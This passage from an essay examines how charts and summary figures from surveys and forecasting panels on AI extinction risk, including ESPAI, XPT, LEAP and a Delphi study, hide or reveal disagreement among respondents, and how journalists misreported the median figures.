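 10% | # # # # # # # # #
  0% +-----------------------------------------
       most worried              least worried
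```

The marks fill 30 of the 200 possible places, or 15%, close to the panel's mean of 15.3%. The worried members are easy to compare, but the rest are barely visible. On a printed chart 10 centimetres tall, the band for the person at 1% would be 1 millimetre high, and the bands for the nine people below 1% would be half a millimetre or less. The chart shows no sharp drop between the two camps, because the step from 5% to 0.5% is small on a linear scale. A logarithmic scale wouldn't work here, because the five bands have to add up to 100%. Column charts therefore show a worried minority well but can't show whether the sceptics disagree with one another.

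Grace's two charts showed a change that the median did not. The median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, but the share of respondents who gave these outcomes at least 50% rose from 3% to 9%. Because the columns are sorted by the probability given to the worst outcome, these respondents form a solid block at one end, which is three times as wide in the 2022 chart.

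The median was 5% again in 2023, although the mean had fallen from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents giving at least 10% from 48% to 38%. A bar chart of the medians would show identical bars for all three surveys, even though the share of very worried respondents first grew and then probably shrank.

The published paper has a column chart of the 2023 answers in a different order from the blog post. Grace and colleagues score each person's overall optimism as a weighted sum of their five probabilities, and arrange the columns from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic. If the weights are symmetrical, someone who gives 50% to "extremely good" and 50% to "extremely bad" gets the same score as someone who is sure that the outcome will be neutral, so their columns would be side by side near the middle of the chart. In the blog post's order, the first person's column would be in the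 block at one end, and the second person's would be among the columns of people who gave the worst outcome no chance.

Ordering respondents by optimism makes it easier to see that many take both extremes seriously. In 2023, 64% gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least 5% to an extremely bad one. The chart therefore shows bands for the worst outcome among optimists as well as pessimists.

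But the worst band now varies in height from column to column, so a reader can no longer find its median or count the people above 10%. Someone who compared the blog post's 2022 chart with the paper's 2023 chart might also conclude that the block of very worried people had broken up, even though the new order alone would scatter some of them.

The published chart shows a random 800 of the 2,704 respondents. On a chart 16 centimetres wide, each person's answer is 0.2 millimetres wide, compared with 0.06 if everyone were included. The sampling has little effect on the overall picture, since the share giving at least 10% would usually be within about three points of the 38% among all respondents. A minority can go missing, as with the thin lines on the timeline charts, but here it would have to be tiny. A view held by five of the 2,704 respondents would be absent about a sixth of the time.

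The paper's main text has no such chart for the three extinction questions, only the bars. Kauk has since plotted the 1,321 answers to the general question on a logarithmic scale, alongside language models' answers.

### What a threshold does

Apart from the median, the most quoted finding from the 2023 survey is that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This is more informative than a median because it shows how many respondents hold a view. The share varied across the four questions in the first table, which is why it is given as a range. A reader who sees the finding alone could mistake that range for a margin of error or a measure of how far apart the respondents were.

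As with cumulative plots, the wording should make clear whether the share includes people who answered exactly 10%, but here it varies. Grace and colleagues use "at least" in their summary and "greater than" in their section on extinction, and AI Impacts wrote "over 10%" in a social media post that DailyAI quoted. "At least" must be correct for the question about losing control, because the median answer was exactly 10%. If 51% had answered more than 10%, the median would have been higher.

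The choice of 10% also affects the result. This table gives the share of people at or above three thresholds in four of the invented panels:

| Panel | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Evenly spread | 70% | 30% | 20% |
| Example panel | 55% | 45% | 20% |
| Lopsided | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A report that used only the 25% threshold would describe the last three panels identically, although one has a continuous range of views, one has two camps of similar size, and one has a small minority and a large majority. The agreeing panel looks the most worried of the four at the 1% threshold and the least worried at either of the others. The lopsided panel's share is the same at every threshold because nobody on it answered between 0.1% and 50%. A share that hardly changes between two thresholds is a sign of a gap in the answers, which a reader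 can notice only with at least two thresholds.

The results of the real surveys are similarly sensitive to the choice of threshold. On the five-outcome question in 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome and 38% gave at least 10%. A writer could truthfully report either that most AI researchers see a substantial risk of catastrophe or that most don't, depending on whether 5% or 10% counts as substantial. In the 2024 results, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%, so the same answers could produce a headline about half of researchers or a quarter of them.

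These figures don't include the share of people who gave the worst outcome a probability of 1% or more. For the 2023 five-outcome question, that share must be at least 58%, because 58% gave the worst outcome 5% or more. At least 64% gave it a probability above zero, since that many gave some probability to both the best and worst outcomes.

None of 1%, 10% or 25% is the right threshold for every reader. An agency that would pay for a safeguard at a risk of 1% needs to know what share of respondents put the risk at 1% or more, while a regulator considering a ban might care about a much higher threshold. Publishing the shares at 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% would take one more line of text. A reverse cumulative plot would let readers choose their own threshold.

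### How journalists reported the 5%

News coverage of the 2023 survey shows how a single figure can be misreported. IFLScience called the 5% median the mean prediction, but the mean for that question was more than three times as high. Gizmodo wrote that, according to leading AI scientists, there was a 5% chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. This presented the middle answer of a divided group as a joint estimate. Gizmodo also matched the figure to the wrong version of the question, since the one about losing control of AI had a median of 10%, and left out the loss of human power that all three versions included.

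TIME (2024) reported instead that a majority of respondents thought there was at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. This is nearly the same as reporting a median of 5%, which means that at least half of respondents answered 5% or more. But readers can't mistake it for an average or a shared estimate, because it describes how many people gave such answers. For the 2024 survey, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gave both the median of 10% and the mean of 18%. The gap between the two is at least a hint that some people gave much higher answers than others.

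Another misreading is that the 5% is the share of researchers who are worried. Grace corrected this in her 2023 blog post, explaining that the figure means the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, not that about 5% of researchers expect one. In the 2022 survey she was discussing, nearly half of the researchers put that chance at 10% or more. The mistake is easy to make because both quantities are percentages, as they are on a dot plot of respondents.

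The actual share of people who are worried can also be a similar size, depending on how the question is asked. Portfolio cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3%, answering in their own words, named existential risk as their main concern. As Portfolio notes, this doesn't contradict the ESPAI, because someone can think a catastrophe has a serious chance of happening but worry more about other problems from day to day.

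The ESPAI also includes direct questions about concern. In the 2024 round, 46% of respondents thought that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43% thought the same of AI causing a catastrophe. A journalist could use those figures to report how many researchers are worried, and the caption of a probability chart could include them so that readers don't mistake the median probability for a share of respondents.

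### Objections to the headline figures

Some critics think the survey shouldn't have produced such numbers at all. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the survey's extinction questions don't specify how extinction would happen, and that its scenarios don't make clear what the AI could do or when. He says such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. Grace replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

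In her reply, she defends asking the question, but van Erven's objection also applies to the charts, since some of the spread may come from people imagining different events. The paper's separate bars for each version of the question show whether wording changes the answers, but not what each person had in mind.

A second objection is that only a handful of people answered the questions on extinction. Grace attributes this impression to the survey's design, which gave respondents different versions of the questions. About a quarter of respondents answered the question about the next 100 years, and a critic who looks only at that question may assume that the rest skipped it. But according to AI Impacts, 97% of respondents answered some version of one kind of question, and 95% answered some version of the other. A small diagram beside the bars, showing how many people got each version, would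 probably have prevented the confusion.

Others suspect that the headline figure comes from people who were already worried and so were keener to take part. Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 responded, and no chart of their answers can show what the other 85% think. Grace's best evidence against a large bias is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of very advanced AI. This makes it unlikely that enthusiasts produced the median. But groups with the same median can differ a lot, so comparing the full distributions would give stronger evidence.

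The FAQ also addresses the concern that people unused to probabilities may write 5% when they mean something like 0.01%. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that wording can have an enormous effect on small numbers, and cite another study in which members of the public gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events and their odds. Training in mathematics may make AI researchers less susceptible to this, and those who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If many people who answered 5% did mean a much smaller number, changing the axis or chart type won't correct the error.

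Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. The bar chart gives a different impression because its error bar extends only 0.6 points on either side of the mean. Replacing the error bar with a line that spans the middle half of the answers, and explaining the line in the caption, would fit her advice better.

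## How forecasting tournaments and expert panels displayed AI risk

The ESPAI collects answers from thousands of researchers without organized discussion. Forecasting tournaments and expert panels usually ask fewer people, but have them explain their answers, read other people's reasons and revise. This process doesn't necessarily bring the answers closer together, so these projects also have to decide how to chart them.

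The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. According to the organizers' *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

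### The XPT answers on two charts

The tournament's report includes a chart of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% for the 88 superforecasters and 3% for the 29 AI experts. The chart places the groups side by side and clearly shows that answers vary a lot within each. But its axis, described in a later forum reanalysis as an inverted log scale, leaves little room for low answers, so about half of the superforecasters appear as a single clump near 0%.

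The forum reanalysis plotted the raw answers from the tournament's public data as a histogram for each group, on a logarithmic axis. The histograms showed that answers inside the clump differed by many powers of ten, and that the highest superforecaster answer was 100 billion times the lowest.

That factor must leave out answers of exactly 0%, which the histograms plot at one in a quadrillion. Even the superforecasters' median is 3.8 trillion times that floor. A logarithmic axis from the floor to 100% covers 15 powers of ten, and the median falls 84% of the way along it. This leaves about the last sixth of the chart for the more worried half of the superforecasters, while a linear axis would leave them almost its full length.

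A range also depends on only two people, the lowest and the highest. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, which redraws XPT answers as ordered predictions and cumulative curves, uses a measure less sensitive to extreme answers, comparing the 5% and 95% quantiles after removing the zeros. For four categories of extinction risk, the upper quantile is between 66,500 and 489,000 times the lower one. A forum comment gives the two quantiles for AI as about one in a million and 37%, a factor of about 390,000. That is about 250,000 times smaller than the factor in the forum reanalysis.

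Removing the zeros discards the answers of the seven people who gave 0% for AI, six of whom were superforecasters. The forum reanalysis kept the zeros in its medians and interquartile ranges but dropped them from its standard deviations, which it warned might be too low as a result. Setting the zeros to the floor value would have been no better. In the example panel, counting the one zero as one in a quadrillion raises the standard deviation from 1.5 powers of ten, the figure without that answer, to 3.2.

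The AI experts' histogram looks quite different from the superforecasters'. Apart from two very low answers, it shows a fairly even spread from one in a thousand to near certainty, without two humps. An even spread over those three powers of ten would have a median of about 3.2%, close to the actual figure. A linear axis wouldn't show two camps either, because two-thirds of such answers would fall below 10% and the rest would form a long tail. The histogram gives no sign that AI experts split into believers and sceptics, although with 29 people a shallow trough could easily go unnoticed.

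The axis matters even more when a report compares forecasts for different dates. These are the median probabilities of extinction caused by AI:

| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.1 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.6 |

As the date gets later, the gap between the two groups shrinks on a logarithmic chart but grows on a linear one. The spread among the AI experts changes in the same way. Their answers for 2030 span about ten orders of magnitude, though some of that spread may come from arbitrary choices between tiny numbers.

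The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later checked the tournament's short-term questions and found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Colouring the answers by each person's track record therefore wouldn't show which side to believe.

### Percentages and odds

The organizers also surveyed 912 members of the public, all college graduates, and found that how people give an answer can matter far more than how a designer charts it. When asked for percentages, respondents gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

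In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These are respectively 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the medians when people answered in percent.

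The median for any cause would move 1 centimetre on a 20-centimetre linear axis. On a logarithmic axis with 4 centimetres for each power of ten, it would move more than 23 centimetres, which is more than the length of the chart used for the example panel. A caption should therefore state whether people entered percentages or odds, and which examples they saw first.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which change had the effect. The examples may have drawn people towards tiny numbers, but asking for a percentage may also draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99. One forum commenter proposed giving the rare examples as percentages and using only common events as examples for odds, which would separate the two effects.

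An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible than the public, because most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems plausible, but even a far weaker effect could matter. If using odds cut the AI experts' median by a factor of ten but didn't change the superforecasters' median, the experts would become the less worried group.

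### How LEAP draws its panel

The institute's later project, LEAP, began in June 2025 and puts new questions every month to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The first three rounds covered AI progress, science and adoption rather than extinction, but their charts had to show similar disagreement.

LEAP's main chart of expert opinion marks the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles of the forecasts, which is much better than showing a median alone. On whether AI will substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of mathematical problems) by 2040, the median forecast was 60%, but the top quarter of experts gave at least 81% and the bottom quarter gave at most 30%.

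Five quantiles still can't show whether people form camps. For the example panel, the quantiles are about 0.006%, 0.1%, 3%, 20% and 50%. The single-peaked panel with the same box plot differs only in the lowest, which is about 0.01%. When a question asks for a quantity, such as AI's share of electricity use, the chart also uses only each expert's median forecast, so readers can see how far the experts disagree but not how unsure each of them is.

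Another LEAP chart compares the medians of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The groups differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not far above the 5% expected by chance. The wide gap between the top and bottom quarters of forecasts shows that experts still disagree, mostly within professions. A reader who saw only the four similar medians might conclude that experts largely agree.

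### A forecast share reported as a probability

One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Respondents forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what happened. On average, experts forecast 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

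The institute's report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, which confused the share of people expected to choose an option with the probability that the option is right. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

The panel's scoring penalizes squared errors, so an expert's best answer is the average share they expect. If an expert gives rapid progress a probability of q, and expects a share a of the panel to choose it if it happens and a share b if it doesn't, the forecast should be

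forecast share = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Very different beliefs can therefore lead to the same answer of 23%:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 60% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

After criticism on a forum, the institute corrected the report in November 2025. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This wording matches the question, but respondents may have understood the question differently. It was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster later said he had misread it.

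The institute asked in this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's choices and score the forecasts. But the question can't also measure what experts believe about AI. Asking for both the probability and the share would have let the institute report each separately. The forum critic noted that this was one of 18 questions, but two others also ask for a percentage of the panel, and he couldn't say whether they have the same problem. The institute replied that several pieces of evidence support each of the report's five main findings, so it didn't think the criticism affected the results much.

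The averages also don't show whether each expert expected a split vote or a unanimous one. They leave 49% for moderate progress, and a bar divided into 28% slow, 49% moderate and 23% rapid looks as if every expert expected a split vote. The bar would look the same if every expert expected a unanimous vote, with 28% of them expecting it to favor slow progress, 49% moderate and 23% rapid.

### The Summit on Existential Security

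The 59 people whose forecasts for artificial general intelligence appeared in the first section also estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They were attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting, and answered in February 2026. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

The published distribution has its tallest bar at 20–29%, a long tail of higher answers, and what the organizers call a secondary cluster at 50% and above. Nine people gave at least 70%. The 75% quantile was 50%, so at least 15 people answered 50% or more, and at least six of them were below 70%. Some people in this cluster may have chosen 50% because it is a round number. The cluster also covers half the scale, so it is much looser than the camps in the example panel.

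The bars group people who interpreted the question differently, so two people in the same bar may fear quite different events. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The question didn't mention AI, and one person's estimate came mostly from other effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization.

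The chart also can't show who is missing. No answer was below 5%, although at least half of the XPT's AI experts gave 3% or less on their narrower question. The organizers point out that most people who work on these risks have already decided the risks are serious, and the data include only those who agreed to publication. A commenter who objected to the label "leaders and key thinkers" thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. That figure is a guess, but the chart's title would be more accurate if it named the summit instead of AI safety leaders.

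### Answers in ranges at Harvard

Respondents to the survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* chose a probability range instead of giving a number: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. The 89 people in the main analysis had come to hear Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

These ranges are convenient for an audience answering on their phones, but they hide most of the disagreement among experts. The lowest range would contain the XPT medians for both superforecasters and AI experts, and half of the example panel. Someone who moved from 0.01% to 4% after the talk would count as unchanged. The form described this range as "very unlikely or impossible", which may have put off people who think a 4% chance of extinction is alarming.

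To calculate averages, the study replaced each answer with the midpoint of its range. This would change the example panel's median from 3% to 7.5%. Its mean would be between 15.9% and 18.5%, because 20% belongs to two ranges and the three people at 20% could have chosen either.

After the event, the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The study's abstract gives it as 70%, which is the midpoint of that range and not a number any respondent entered. The 20-point rise exaggerates the change, since 54 of the 89 respondents stayed in the same range and the mean rose by only 6.4 points.

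The study also groups people by how much they already knew about the subject and reports how many in each group moved up or down. Among the 15 who had heard a little, 60% moved up and nobody moved down. Among the ten self-described experts, two moved down and nobody moved up. These shares show the direction of change but not its size, and two people are too few to establish a trend among experts.

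### Averages from a Delphi panel

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three such rounds with 272 experts from September to November 2025. For each AI risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The worst level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the results aren't comparable with estimates of extinction.

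The ridgeline plot of the results shows the average distribution for each risk, a pooled outcome distribution in which disagreement between experts looks the same as each expert's own uncertainty. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5%. That average could result from every expert giving 21.5%, or from three-quarters giving 2% and the rest giving 80%.

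Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, but the ridgelines can't show this disagreement. The 95% confidence interval for the 21.5% average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so this interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 14 points if 34 people rated this one, and 31 if 163 did. The raters also varied from risk to risk, so differences between neighbouring ridgelines may partly reflect who rated each risk.

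Rounds of feedback may narrow the spread of answers before anyone charts them. Experts saw histograms of the previous round's answers along with other people's reasons. An expert whose answer was far from the rest might then change it to correct a misunderstanding, because of a good argument, or to avoid standing out. But the form already contained each expert's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Feedback also doesn't always produce agreement. In the XPT, the two sides were about as far apart after months of discussion as they were before.

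The ridgelines wouldn't show such a narrowing even if it was large. If everyone on the example panel moved halfway towards the mean in each of two rounds, the standard deviation would fall from 23 points to about 6, but the mean would stay at 15.3% and an average curve would look the same. Saeri and colleagues have published all their data, so someone could chart the individual answers from the first and last rounds. The chart should include only the 214 people who completed all three rounds, because dropouts could otherwise make it look as if people had changed their minds.

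### Researchers beside language models

In a November 2026 study, Kauk asked 241 language models the ESPAI's general question on extinction. A box plot on a logarithmic axis compares their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023. The boxes show the middle half of the answers, and the whiskers show the middle 90%, which ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers.

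The researchers' lower whisker marks their 5% quantile, which is 0%, but it appears to end at 0.1% because the chart's scale starts there. At least 66 researchers must have answered 0%. The lower half of the researchers, up to their median of 5%, takes up 1.7 powers of ten on the chart, and anyone who answered less than 0.1% looks the same as someone who answered exactly 0.1%.

Such a floor can conceal much of the spread in the XPT superforecasters' answers. Their lowest nonzero answer was one in 100 billion or less, so the lower half of their answers covers at least 8.6 powers of ten. A floor of 0.1% would reduce that range to 0.6 powers of ten.

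The floor also affects how divided the researchers look beside the models. On Kauk's chart, the researchers' whiskers are about 4.3 times as long as the models'. They would be 23 times as long with a floor of one in a quadrillion, and 5.7 times as long on a linear axis. The caption explains the floor, and the text gives the true range. Printing the number of researchers at the bottom of the axis would help readers who look only at the picture.

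The models' box is also narrow because each model's value is the average of five runs, which removes much of the variation between runs, while each researcher answered only once. Based on the study's reliability figures, single runs would have a standard deviation roughly a quarter larger. The models aren't independent judges either, because they share training data that probably includes published expert surveys. Kauk warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

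| Display | Feature shown | Feature hidden |
|---|---|---|
| XPT report's chart of AI extinction risk | Differences between groups and a wide spread of higher answers | Disagreement among superforecasters near 0% |
| Forum histograms of the same answers | Powers of ten between sceptics, and the AI experts' fairly even spread | Distances between high answers, and how far zeros lie from the rest |
| LEAP's five quantiles | Range of the middle half and middle 80% of experts | Camps, and each expert's own uncertainty |
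| LEAP's average scenario shares | How the average expert expects the panel to vote in 2030 | The probability experts give to each scenario, and whether they agree |
| Summit distribution | A long tail and a loose group at 50% or more | Which event each person had in mind, and the views of people who weren't there |
| Harvard's answer ranges | Approximate level of worry, and the direction of large changes | All differences below 5%, and the size of changes |
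| Delphi ridgelines | Average probability of each level of harm | Disagreement between experts, and any narrowing between rounds |
| Box plot of researchers and language models | Models' narrow range beside the researchers' wide one | Differences among researchers at or below 0.1%, and variation between a model's runs |
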